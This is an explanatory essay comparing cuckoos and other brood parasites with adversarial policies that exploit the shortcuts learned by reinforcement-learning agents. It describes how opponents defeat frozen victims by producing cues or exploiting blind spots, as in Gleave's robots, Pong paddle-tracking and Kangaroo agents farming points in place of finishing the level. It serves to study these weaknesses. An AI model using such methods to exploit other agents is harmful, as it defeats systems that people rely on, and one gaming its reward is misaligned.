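# How learned policies' reliance on simple cues makes them exploitable by other agents

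## What policies, cues and brood parasites are

An agent that learns from reward tends to respond to cues that have accompanied success. A cue is an observable feature of the agent's surroundings that usually accompanies something that matters. A small songbird puts food into a wide-open, brightly coloured mouth because such a mouth nearly always belongs to one of its own chicks. A trading program might buy when orders pile up on one side of a market because prices have usually risen afterwards. Such a rule is a shortcut if it works under training conditions but can fail when the cue no longer accompanies the thing it stands for. Shortcuts take little effort and are mostly right, but other agents can exploit them by producing the cue themselves, as when another bird's chick opens its mouth or another trader places orders.

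The central question is whether the learned agents that people deploy will share such shortcuts, so that other agents can exploit them. People have more reason to look for a trick that works on most programs of a kind than for one that works on a single program. Relevant research comes from biologists, who study birds that get other birds to raise their young, and from machine-learning researchers, who build programs solely to make another program lose.

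### Policies, games and exploitability

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. For example, a chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and adjust its play over millions of games. The agent learns a policy, which is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives tit-for-tat as an example of a very simple policy, which copies the other player's last move. Most policies relevant to this report are large neural networks, and nobody can simply read the rule from the numbers inside them.

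In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other player's loss. A penalty shoot-out is an example, because every goal for the kicker is a goal against the keeper. Haggling over a used car is not zero-sum, because the buyer and seller may both end up better off than without a deal.

Two-player zero-sum games have a convenient property: there is a way of playing that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors it consists of choosing each throw at random with probability one third. Any departure from that mix gives an opponent something to work with, and exploitability measures how much. Murphy defines it for a pair of policies, π₁ and π₂, where J is the average reward to player one:

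exploitability = ½ [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ]

The maximum runs over every policy player one could switch to, and the minimum over every policy player two could switch to. Suppose both players throw rock 60% of the time and split the rest evenly between paper and scissors. If player one switches to paper every time, it wins 60% of throws, loses 20% and draws the rest, for an average gain of 0.4 per throw. If player two makes that switch instead, player one loses an average of 0.4 per throw, so the second term is −0.4 and the formula gives ½ (0.4 − (−0.4)) = 0.4. If both players throw each move a third of the time, the result is zero because neither can gain by switching, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

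The measure depends on the worst possible opponent, so a policy's record against ordinary opponents can be a poor guide to it. The same rock-heavy player comes out 0.16 ahead per throw against a crowd that throws scissors 60% of the time, but it would still lose heavily to an opponent who always threw paper.

In all but the smallest games, finding that worst opponent exactly is hard. Murphy notes that reinforcement learning can be used to search for it, by training an opponent against a fixed policy. The amount this opponent wins is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. A search that finds nothing proves much less, because a better search might have succeeded. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, call an opponent of this sort an adversarial policy, and the agent it plays against the victim. To make the idea relevant outside the laboratory, they assume that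 the adversary cannot tamper with the victim's inputs or inner workings, and can only make moves open to any participant. A pedestrian, for example, can wave at a driverless car but cannot edit its camera feed. They also assume that the victim stays fixed, which they defend as realistic because engineers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it. Freezing prevents new faults from being introduced, but it also lets an attacker practise against a policy that does not change.

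A learning agent also needs opponents, and the easiest way to supply them is self-play, in which the agent trains against current or past copies of itself. In chess, one policy can play both White and Black if the two sides' pieces are swapped in the input. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, reached a superhuman level at chess and Go through self-play. Murphy reports a proof that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything. In games with hidden information, such as poker, it can instead cycle through strategies, as a player might switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and the resulting policies can be easy to exploit.

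Even for chess and Go, the convergence proof offers limited reassurance because it describes an idealised process. An actual network is trained on only a small fraction of the possible positions, most of them reached against an opponent that plays much as it does. Gleave and colleagues suggest that adversaries can find weaknesses that the similar opponents in self-play never expose. Testing often misses these weaknesses too. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* points out that researchers typically train and test a reinforcement-learning policy in the same environment. A high score therefore doesn't measure how well the policy will cope with new situations.

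### Brood parasites

A brood parasite is an animal that leaves its young for another species, the host, to raise. The most famous is the common cuckoo of Europe and Asia. Preston (2026), in *These animal mothers expect other species to raise their young*, describes how the cuckoo lays its egg in a host's nest. The female watches the nests of her preferred host. Her plumage resembles a sparrowhawk's, which may help her by keeping smaller birds at a distance. She picks a nest that already has eggs so that her own will develop in step with them. When the way is clear, she darts in, takes one or more of the host's eggs in her beak, lays her own and leaves for good.

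A cuckoo lays its egg in about 3 to 10 seconds, while birds that raise their own young take 20 to 103 minutes, according to *Why cuckoos remove host eggs* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). Speed matters because hosts attack cuckoos they catch at the nest and occasionally kill them. Wang and colleagues filmed cuckoos laying in the nests of Oriental reed warblers in northern China. The cuckoos took 8.1 seconds on average in empty nests, but 5.1 seconds both in nests with a host egg to bite and in nests where the researchers had left a blue stick, so they may steal eggs mainly to lay faster.

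The cuckoo chick usually hatches a little before the host's young. About two days later, while still naked and blind, it begins to work each egg or host chick onto its back and heave it over the rim of the nest. The urge typically fades by about the fifth day. Anderson, Moskát and colleagues (2009), in *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks*, left the host's eggs in 21 great reed warbler nests that held a cuckoo chick, and the chick got rid of every egg in all 21. Evicting eggs slows the chick's growth for some days, but it catches up before it leaves the nest. Preston writes that the foster parents do not interfere, even when they are close by. They go on to feed the cuckoo chick, in response to its bright red gape and begging call, until it may be several times their size.

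About one bird species in a hundred reproduces only by brood parasitism. Kennerley, Somveille and colleagues (2022) count 104 such species in *The overlooked complexity of avian brood parasite–host relationships*. Hosts are known for 83 of them, which together use 1,585 species, or 14% of all bird species. In some places the risk to a single nest is high. Wang and colleagues found cuckoo eggs in 61 of 106 warbler nests at one of their sites in 2021. Anderson and colleagues describe the rate at their Hungarian site as unusually high, with between 41% and 68% of great reed warbler nests receiving a cuckoo egg each year.

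Carroll, Ricemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic resources for comparative analyses of obligate avian brood parasitism*, date seven independent origins of brood parasitism in birds, from over 30 million years ago in two lineages of cuckoo to between 1.6 and 4.5 million years ago in the cowbirds of the Americas. With seven origins and well over a thousand host species, the hosts' weakness is unlikely to be a quirk of one species. Detailed knowledge is much narrower, though. Of the 1,810 studies that Kennerley and colleagues reviewed, 57% dealt with just two parasites, the common cuckoo and the brown-headed cowbird.

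When a parasite chick destroys the host's brood, the host usually loses the whole breeding attempt. Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014), in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites*, add that the parents lose the time they spend raising the parasite chick, which they could have used to start a new brood. Other parasites do less harm. The chicks of cowbirds and of whydahs, a group of African finches, typically grow up alongside the host's own young, according to *Highly virulent avian brood-parasitic species show elevated embryonic metabolic rates*.

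### How the two cases line up

The parts of the comparison correspond roughly like this:

| Role | In the nest | In the machine case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that loses out | Host | Victim |
| Agent that exploits it | Brood parasite | Adversarial policy |
| Rule that gives the opening | Feeding rule: put food into a begging mouth | Learned response to an observation |
| Process that shaped the rule | Evolution | Training |
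| What that process favours | Surviving offspring | Reward |

This analogy proves nothing by itself. It is useful only if findings about brood parasitism lead to predictions about learned policies that experiments can test, and some of the rows already fit loosely. A cuckoo benefits from the host's food but not from the host's failure as such, whereas an opponent in a zero-sum game gains exactly what the victim loses. Hosts can evolve defences over generations, while a frozen network doesn't change until someone retrains it. An adversarial policy is also trained against one particular victim, whereas natural selection has adapted the cuckoo to whole populations of hosts.

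### Producing a cue and finding a blind spot

An exploiter can go about its work in two quite different ways, and discussions of "fooling" an agent tend to run them together.

One way to exploit another agent is to produce a cue that it relies on. The exploiter may copy the cue or exaggerate it. Some cuckoo eggs match the colour and spotting of the host's own eggs, and Preston describes a Japanese cuckoo whose chick has a yellow mouth and a yellow mark under each wing. The chick displays the marks when its foster parents arrive, so the nest seems to hold extra mouths. An exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural object does is called a supernormal stimulus. In either case the victim responds as it usually does, and its response would be right if the cue were accurate.

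The other way is to lead the victim into a blind spot, a kind of situation that its policy misjudges because it never learned to represent it adequately. The exploiter doesn't need to imitate anything. Gleave and colleagues' simulated robots lost to opponents that lay on the ground in contorted poses, which in ordinary play would only indicate that the opponent was losing. The victim's behavior in a blind spot may not make sense under any interpretation of the situation.

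Reliance on a cue and a blind spot call for different tests. If the victim is responding to a cue, adding that cue to an otherwise normal scene should trigger the response, and a stronger version of the cue should often trigger a stronger response. A blind spot may have no single feature that can be isolated in this way. Hiding the exploiter from the victim cannot distinguish the two, because both depend on what the victim observes. The remedies also differ. An agent that relies too heavily on one cue could require further evidence before acting, but it might then sometimes reject the real thing, as when a bird fails to feed its own hungry chick. An agent with a blind spot gains little from more evidence of the same kind if it cannot interpret what it already has. It needs experience of the situation or a better way of representing it.

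A real case can involve both a cue and a blind spot. A warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is responding to a cue, but when it stands by while the chick pushes the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, it looks more like an agent in a blind spot, since the chick is not mimicking anything at that moment and the parent seems to have no response to what the chick is doing. The cuckoo depends on both weaknesses, and a host that lost either one would be much harder to exploit.

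## Why evolution and training both settle on simple cues

A warbler puts food into a wide-open mouth without checking whose it is. In a nest without a cuckoo, checking would take time on every visit and gain nothing. Whether checking is worth the time depends on how common impostors are, and an invented example shows how quickly the answer can change.

Suppose an agent meets a stream of others that ask for help. Helping a genuine case earns the agent 1, helping an impostor costs it 4, and a reliable check costs 0.1 per case. Let s be the share of impostors. An agent that helps whenever it sees the cue earns, on average per case:

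(1 − s) − 4s

An agent that checks every case and turns the impostors away earns:

(1 − s) − 0.1

A policy that checks and one that relies on the simple cue gain the same amount from genuine cases. If a share s of cases are fake, relying on the cue loses an average of 4s per case, while checking reduces the gain by 0.1 per case. Checking is therefore better only if s is above 2.5%.

| Share of impostors | Trusting the cue earns | Checking earns |
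|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2.5% | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.70 |

When impostors make up 2% of cases, an agent still does better by trusting the cue than by checking. At 20%, trusting the cue earns nothing, the same as helping nobody, while checking still earns 0.70.

The break-even share is what the agent loses by running the check divided by what it loses to one impostor. If the check is perfect, the agent's gain from a genuine case doesn't affect this share. If the check also rejected 5% of genuine cases, the break-even share would rise to about 3.7%. Such errors help determine a host bird's threshold for rejecting an egg.

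Evolution and training both fit a rule to the past share of impostors. If an agent meets none during training, checking lowers its payoff by 0.1 every time with no benefit, so training favours a policy that doesn't check. The agent also gets no practice at telling impostors from genuine cases. But the share of impostors can change. When every agent in a population trusts the same cue, anyone who can produce it benefits, and impostors can multiply until the rule no longer benefits the agents that follow it. A frozen network would trust the cue as much when impostors made up 20% of cases as it did when they made up 2%.

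### Gull chicks and the red patch

Long before anyone trained a neural network to play games, biologists had shown that an animal may act on very little information. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied herring gull chicks, which peck at a red patch on the parent's yellow beak to get food. The patch is a sign stimulus, a simple feature that is enough to trigger a behaviour. Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard gull heads with patches of different colours in different positions, and compared how often they pecked at each.

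The rule works because little else in a gull's nest looks like a parent's beak, so a chick that follows it will nearly always peck at a parent. Hailman notes in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* that chicks of this related species rarely peck unless a parent is there.

Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck found that gull chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at an accurate three-dimensional model of a gull's head. The rod was a supernormal stimulus that exaggerated the redness and contrast of the beak and left out the rest of the bird. Similarly, when Tinbergen and his students offered birds plaster eggs, most preferred eggs that were larger than their own and had stronger colours and markings.

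The textbook account of the classic gull experiment is partly wrong. The biologist Carel ten Cate obtained Tinbergen's original data sheets, which had survived in Leiden, and compared them with Tinbergen's publications. His former doctoral student Machteld (2013) describes the comparison on a laboratory blog. Ten Cate found that successive accounts drifted away from the data, including in how they described the experiment's method and results. In the original results, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted the figures to allow for it. He went on to describe a corrected experiment that he never ran.

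ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions with replicas of the old models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, it was not the favourite, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first. So Tinbergen's guess about the flaw was right, and the preference for red is real, though his own data never showed it.

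It is less clear why chicks peck more at the banded rod than at a real head. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that chicks are adapted to the angle from which they first see the parent's bill as they crouch in the nest. A thesis on a related gull, *Pecking response in Lesser Black-backed Gull chicks Larus fuscus*, found little support for this. It found some evidence that food preferences guide the pecking, since the chicks also chose food that was red, thin or striped with white, but the experiments could not rule out other explanations. If the food explanation is correct, pecking at the rod is less of a mistake than it looks, because the chick would be responding to signs of food as well as signs of a parent.

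### Why the best response can lie beyond anything rewarded

Laboratory studies of learning show a better-understood way that exaggerated responses arise. In the late 1950s the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for responding to light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, but not at 560. Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, report that when Hanson tested the birds on other colours, they strongly preferred 540 to 550, although they had never been rewarded at 540. Their responses also dropped sharply at 530 and below. Psychologists call this effect peak shift. After an animal learns to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one, its strongest response shifts past the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one.

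Kenneth Spence had proposed a mechanism in 1937. Reward makes the animal more inclined to respond to 550 and, to a lesser degree, to its neighbours. The missing reward makes it less inclined to respond to 560 and, again to a lesser degree, to its neighbours. The animal's response to any colour is the difference between the two. Some invented numbers show how the peak moves:

| Wavelength (nm) | Attraction from 550 | Aversion from 560 | Net response |
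|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 4 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 540 | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 550 | 10 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 560 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The animal responds most strongly to the 540 light because that light evokes most of the attraction to the rewarded colour but only half the aversion to the unrewarded one. If this account is right, the shift should be larger when the two training colours are closer together, and should disappear if the animal never learns to tell a rewarded colour from a similar unrewarded one. Experiments have confirmed both predictions.

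Spence's bell-shaped curves work less well for loudness or brightness, where responses often keep climbing as the stimulus gets stronger. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, propose a model that covers both cases. They describe a stimulus as a list of numbers, one for how strongly it activates each receptor cell in the eye or ear. The overlap between two stimuli is the sum, over all the receptors, of one activation multiplied by the other. If s⁺ is the rewarded stimulus and s⁻ the unrewarded one, the response to a new stimulus s rises with:

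d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

In an eye with just two receptors, an unrewarded stimulus might activate them at (0.5, 0.5) and a rewarded one at (0.4, 0.7). The formula gives the unrewarded stimulus 0.05 and the rewarded one 0.10. Another step of the same size in the same direction leads to (0.3, 0.9). This stimulus scores 0.15, even though the animal has never seen it. The score keeps rising in that direction until the receptors reach their limits.

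A weaker stimulus can be the exaggerated one, because exaggeration depends on the direction of the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded stimuli. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite an experiment in which some rats got a reward for responding to a noise of 87 decibels but not to one of 78, and other rats had the opposite training. In both groups, responses rose from the unrewarded noise towards the rewarded one.

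Wavelength behaves differently because changing a light's colour mostly shifts activation from some receptors to others without adding to the total. If the new colour is far enough from the rewarded one, their activation patterns barely overlap and the response declines, as it did in Hanson's pigeons.

The same model may explain some of the birds' unusual egg preferences. Ringed plovers lay brown-speckled eggs on sand or gravel, but in a 1937 experiment they preferred dummies with black speckles on white. If the egg is the positive stimulus and the ground around it is the negative one, an egg that contrasts more with the ground should draw a stronger response. Ghirlanda and Enquist call this conclusion provisional because the experimenters tried no other dummies that could have tested it.

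*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed the evidence on supernormal stimuli, which ethologists had treated as a matter of instinct, and peak shift, which psychologists had treated as a matter of learning, and found no difference in principle between the two. The patterns were much the same in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and did not depend on whether an animal had learned its response or inherited it. This is the best biological reason to expect that evolution and training will leave similar weaknesses for other agents to exploit. The review also found that animals respond much more strongly to some novel stimuli than to familiar ones when the novel stimulus is more intense, but only slightly more strongly when it rearranges the same amount of stimulation. An exploiter should therefore gain more by making its signal louder or larger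 than by slightly changing its colour.

Preferring colours further from the unrewarded one is reasonable as long as no other agent is producing colours to exploit that preference. If a 560 nm light is never rewarded and colours are hard to tell apart, a 540 nm light is less likely than a 550 nm light to be a misread 560. Baddeley, Osorio and Jones studied this effect, called peak shift, in poultry chicks in *Generalization of color by chickens*, and modelled it as Bayesian inference from uncertain evidence.

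People can depart from the pigeons' pattern, but the risk remains. Livesey and McLaren taught 32 students to sort two very similar greens, one slightly yellower and one slightly bluer, with an unrelated task between trials to make direct comparison difficult. They then tested the students on 15 hues. At first the students were most accurate a few steps beyond the training colours, but after they had seen the wider range, their accuracy kept rising out to the extremes. A second experiment linked the early peak shift to students' inability to describe the difference between the colours in words. A rule such as "the bluer ones go on the right" therefore extended the response to more extreme hues, where a pigeon's response would have faded.

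### Small networks as receivers

In 1993 the biologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak studied the evolution of signals by training small neural networks to recognise them. They wanted to know why males of some species have burdensome ornaments such as very long tails. One possible explanation is receiver bias, the idea that females already respond to certain features before any male has them. *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals* calls this a receiver-first mechanism, as opposed to one in which the signal changes first and the response follows. The idea doesn't explain where the bias comes from, and Enquist and Arak suspected that learning to recognise anything would produce one.

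Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, describes Enquist and Arak's set-up. Each network had an artificial retina of 6 × 6 cells, ten cells in a middle layer and one output cell, which stood for accepting or rejecting a male. The images were crude birds made of black squares, with tails two squares long for the network's own species and one square long for another species. Enquist and Arak changed the connections with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies the best-scoring networks and makes small random changes to the copies.

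After training, Enquist and Arak showed the networks birds with longer tails than any in the training images. The networks responded more strongly to these than to the species they had been trained to recognize. This hidden preference was an unselected by-product of learning to tell species apart, and a male that grew a longer tail could have exploited it at once. Enquist and Arak argued that such biases are inevitable in recognition systems and could drive the evolution of exaggerated signals. They later reported similar hidden preferences for flowers with particular petals and for symmetrical patterns.

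In *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, Dawkins and Guilford (1995) objected that networks with so few units differ from real visual systems in important ways. They argued that the networks' responses to exaggerated signals did not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal responses in animals. They added that the preference for symmetry could be an artefact of how the modellers had set up the task.

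Kamo and two colleagues made a more damaging criticism in 1998, when they rebuilt the network and could not reproduce the result. They trained 20 networks for 10,000 generations. In each generation, every network saw 150 images: 50 of its own species, 50 of the other species and 50 random patterns. It gained a point for accepting its own species and lost one for accepting anything else. The best ten networks each left two copies, and the other ten left none. By the end, the networks accepted their own species 98.1% of the time and the other species 2.6% of the time. They accepted a bird with a tail three squares long significantly less often than their own species, though still often. Kamo and colleagues also used grey squares to test tails of fractional length, in case they had missed a small shift, but the response still peaked at exactly two squares.

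Kamo's thesis describes the 1993 result as "completely wrong", but the evidence supports a narrower claim, because Enquist and Arak had not described their training fully enough for anyone to repeat it exactly. Kamo lists several reasons the first networks might have learned the task badly, including training that stopped too early and problems with the random patterns.

The choice of random patterns strongly affected the results. Kamo and colleagues gave each pattern between five and eight black squares so that a network couldn't solve the task by counting squares and ignoring their arrangement. When they used patterns with only two black squares, the networks accepted an unfamiliar bird with longer wings about as often as their own species. When they left out the random patterns, the networks still rejected the other species but responded more to unfamiliar images in general. When they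 generated new random patterns every generation, the networks learned less well, and the final ones accepted about 20% of the other species' images and 60% of the random ones.

Even a very simple network does not inevitably develop a hidden preference for exaggeration. Whether it does depends on what it has learned to reject. A network without this preference can still be exploited, because a signaller doesn't need a stronger response than the natural one if the natural one is enough. In the failed replication, Kamo's carefully trained networks still accepted long-tailed birds that they had never seen. Far more training does not necessarily close such gaps, since KataGo, a superhuman Go program, misjudges certain groups of stones.

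The dispute ended in a collaboration. Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) simulated signallers and receivers that evolve together, again with neural networks as the receivers. They argue that recognition biases can push signals towards costly exaggeration after all. They reject a rival explanation, that signals become exaggerated because this helps receivers learn them faster, arguing that this would work only if the senders are related or the same sender and receiver meet repeatedly. Long training had removed the bias from Kamo's earlier networks, but in his thesis he had already found that it returned when networks had short lives and each new generation had to learn from scratch. Signals then became more exaggerated than when networks inherited what their predecessors had learned.

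Real animals have other sources of bias that these models leave out. *Endless forms of sexual selection*, a review of how mating preferences evolve, separates biases that arise in a sense organ, such as the retina, from those that arise when the brain processes its signals. Experience can generally change the later stages more easily.

### Shortcuts in trained agents

Machine-learning researchers also came to study reliance on simple cues, because their programs kept succeeding for the wrong reasons. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) gave the problem its usual name, "shortcut learning". An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on, and then miss a cow on a beach.

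Shortcuts can help a network do its task, so better training may not remove them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that a person would see no change but a trained network would put each one in a different class. They labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on the result. Although the labels looked wrong to a person, with dogs labelled as cats, for example, the new network did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The faint patterns that had fooled the first network must therefore have carried real information about the classes. A network makes good use of its data by relying on these patterns, but an attacker can change them without changing the object in the picture.

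Agents that act can make the same kind of mistake, as one did in Pong, an early video game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions a person can read. One part lists the objects on the screen and their positions, another works out relations such as the distance between two objects, and a decision tree picks the move from those relations. When the researchers read their Pong agent's tree, they found that the agent was comparing its paddle's vertical position with that of the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball.

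Using the opponent's paddle to track the ball made sense during training. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%. The paddle is also easier to read because, unlike the ball, it doesn't flicker on the screen.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing as before. Although the ball was still visible, their agents' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of standard deep-learning agents, which choose moves directly from the screen image. That drop alone might only show that a missing paddle confuses a network that has never seen such a screen. The decision tree makes the case much stronger, at least for the readable agents, because it shows the rule they were using.

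Importance maps, which researchers often use to inspect networks, had not revealed the problem. These maps highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's decision. For the standard agents, they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would hope for in a competent player, but they could not show what the agent used each object for.

An earlier paper, *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), describes a Pong agent trained against a hand-written opponent. When the opponent followed the ball only as it approached and otherwise moved at random, the agent could not score above 15 points even after 10,000 rounds of training. An opponent that always followed the ball was much easier to learn against. The researchers suspected that agents were inferring the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, and judged agents trained in this way unsuitable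 for playing people, who move less predictably.

Neither study trained an opponent to exploit this habit, but the habit leaves an opening because the opponent controls the cue. After returning the ball, an opponent could legally move its paddle somewhere misleading, and an agent that tracks the paddle might well follow it.

Delfosse and colleagues also studied the game Kangaroo, where agents show a different fault that can look much the same from outside. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points. Trained agents stay at the bottom and punch monkeys. They have learned exactly the behavior that the reward favored, so the reward needs correcting. Adding a reward for getting closer to the joey was enough to make the agents finish the level. In Pong, the reward was fine, but the agent had found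 a shortcut that depended on how one particular opponent moved.

Researchers fixed the problem in Pong by deleting the opponent's paddle from the list of objects the agent could use. An agent trained without it learned to play both the normal game and the version with an invisible opponent, mainly by hitting steep shots that are hard to return. The fix worked because the researchers could read the agent's rule and already knew that the ball was what mattered.

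## How a cuckoo chick gets its hosts to feed it

Reed warblers feed a lone cuckoo chick about as often as they would a brood of four of their own young, and for longer. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies 1999), a lecture on field experiments by Davies and other biologists, reports that they feed it for about 20 days in the nest and a further two weeks after it leaves. Reed warblers will feed any chick in their nest, so the cuckoo needs no special signal to be accepted. The amount of food is harder to explain, because the parents could accept the cuckoo and still bring it only one chick's share.

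Biologists had long suspected that a cuckoo chick's large body, bright red mouth and intense begging get its hosts to feed it. Experiments have since tested all three, and most of the effect comes from the sound of its begging.

### Size, sound and the feeding rule

In a study published in 1998, Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble first tested the effect of body size. They replaced the young in reed warbler nests with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick. The warblers brought these chicks significantly less food than they would bring a cuckoo, and about as much as they would bring one warbler chick, so size alone did not explain how much they feed a cuckoo.

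The big chicks called differently from a cuckoo. A single reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, and a blackbird or thrush chick about once. A whole brood of reed warblers together makes 3.6 calls a second, and one cuckoo makes 5.6. Each cuckoo call resembles a warbler chick's thin "si", but the calls come so fast that one cuckoo sounds like a brood of warblers to a human ear and looks like one on a sonogram.

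The researchers then put a loudspeaker beside the nests that held a single blackbird or thrush chick. When it played cuckoo begging calls, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would have fed a cuckoo. Recordings of a brood of warblers had the same effect. This is close to an ideal test of whether an agent relies on a cue, because only the sound changed. To check whether any noise from a loudspeaker would make parents work harder, the researchers also played recordings at nests with ordinary warbler broods. The calls of one warbler chick made no difference there, while cuckoo calls and brood calls both increased feeding.

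A cuckoo chick calls about one and a half times as fast as a whole brood of warblers, yet its foster parents bring it only as much food as they would bring a brood. The reason is that warblers set their feeding rate by combining the rate of calling with the area of open mouths in the nest. Together, the two signals track the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone. This may be because rapid calling could come from four fairly hungry chicks or from two starving ones, and the number of mouths helps to tell these apart. Mouths alone are a poor guide to how long it has been since the last meal.

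A simplified version of the rule shows how the cuckoo makes up its shortfall. Suppose parents add the mouth area, counted in warbler-sized mouths, to the number of calls per second. The call rates below are measured, but the equal weighting and the mouth areas of the larger chicks are invented.

| In the nest | Mouth area | Calls per second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reed warbler chick | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
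| One blackbird chick | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Four reed warbler chicks | 4 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| One cuckoo chick | 2 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

The cuckoo shows the parents half as much open mouth as a brood does. If it called only as fast as a brood, its total would be 5.6, about a quarter too low. Its extra two calls a second make up the difference. Real warblers must weigh the signals somewhat differently, because this sum gives the blackbird chick a much higher total than a single warbler chick, but the warblers fed the two about the same amount.

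Using two cues doesn't protect the host from impostors here, because when a rule adds cues together, a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A warbler that checked whether the two cues agreed would have reason to suspect an impostor, since its own young would hardly ever produce more than five calls a second from one mouth. But the same check would sometimes seriously harm the warbler's own brood, for instance when some of the chicks were hidden behind the others.

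Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, considered three other explanations for such rapid calling. The chicks weren't calling faster because they needed more food than a warbler brood, since a single cuckoo grew at about the same rate as four warbler chicks combined, and more slowly than a blackbird chick. Nor did the calling seem to be a way of warding off rejection, because it rose and fell with hunger and served entirely to get food. The results were mixed on whether cuckoos are greedier than host chicks because they have no relatives in the nest to consider. Cuckoos extracted more food than warbler broods relative to one measure of need, but not relative to another.

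Cuckoo chicks don't make their hosts work as hard as they can. When researchers enlarge a warbler brood, the parents can work harder than they do for a cuckoo, at least for a short time. Davies suggests that pushing them this hard may not benefit the chick, because it depends on them for weeks and they have not evolved to sustain such a pace. van Oosten (2023), in *Food Provisioning and Body Mass of Nestling Meadow Pipits and Cuckoos*, notes that reed warblers and a few other hosts feed young cuckoos at most as often as their own broods, although people often think of the chicks as insatiable. An opponent in a zero-sum game would have no reason to limit its demands in this way.

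### The red mouth

Popular accounts usually attribute much of the cuckoo chick's success to its bright red gape. The gape looks like a textbook supernormal stimulus because it is much redder than the mouths of the host's own chicks, and Tinbergen's experiments with gull chicks make the idea easy to believe.

Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, tested whether a red mouth gets a chick more food from three common hosts: robins, dunnocks and reed warblers. They coloured the mouths of some of the hosts' own chicks red and left others in the same nest untreated. Parents of all three species fed the two groups equally. But chicks in a nest compete for food, and parents might respond to red mouths by bringing more food overall without favouring any one chick. The researchers therefore also changed the mouth colour of whole reed warbler broods, and the feeding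 rate stayed the same.

These results are strong evidence against the popular explanation for these hosts. The area of open mouth is still one of the two cues in the warblers' rule, though, and Noble and colleagues left open the possibility that colour matters under some conditions. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, raised the more basic objection that earlier experimenters had not considered how the colours look to a bird. Birds see ultraviolet light, which people cannot, so two mouths that match to a person may look different to a warbler.

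Tanaka and colleagues used a model of bird vision to compare the chicks of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo with those of one of its Japanese hosts, the red-flanked bluetail. The parasite's colours were more visible than the host chick's, and they differed in hue mainly because they reflected more ultraviolet. Greater visibility could well help in a dark nest. But the model shows only what a parent can see, and the researchers said that hosts' responses to the exaggerated colours still needed testing. For the common cuckoo, the direct evidence is still that chicks with reddened mouths got no extra food.

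### One exaggerated chick or an ordinary brood

Biologists have described the cuckoo chick's call both as a supernormal stimulus and as mimicry of a brood, depending partly on what they compare it with. The call is exaggerated compared with that of a single warbler chick, since the cuckoo calls nearly 19 times as fast and gets far more food. But it calls only about 1.6 times as fast as a brood of four warblers and gets the same amount of food as the whole brood.

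"Supernormal" implies that the call draws a stronger response than the natural object does, and the evidence doesn't show this if the natural object is a brood. The loudspeaker trials come closest to a fair comparison, because the parents saw the same lone blackbird or thrush chick whether they heard a cuckoo or a brood of warblers. They responded alike to both, though the trials might have missed a modest advantage for the faster call. This result favours describing the call as mimicry of a brood, but "mimicry" suggests a likeness to the real thing, and the nest visibly holds one huge chick. Kilner and Davies put more weight on the rule that the parents follow. The chick calls as much as that rule requires, given how little mouth area it can display.

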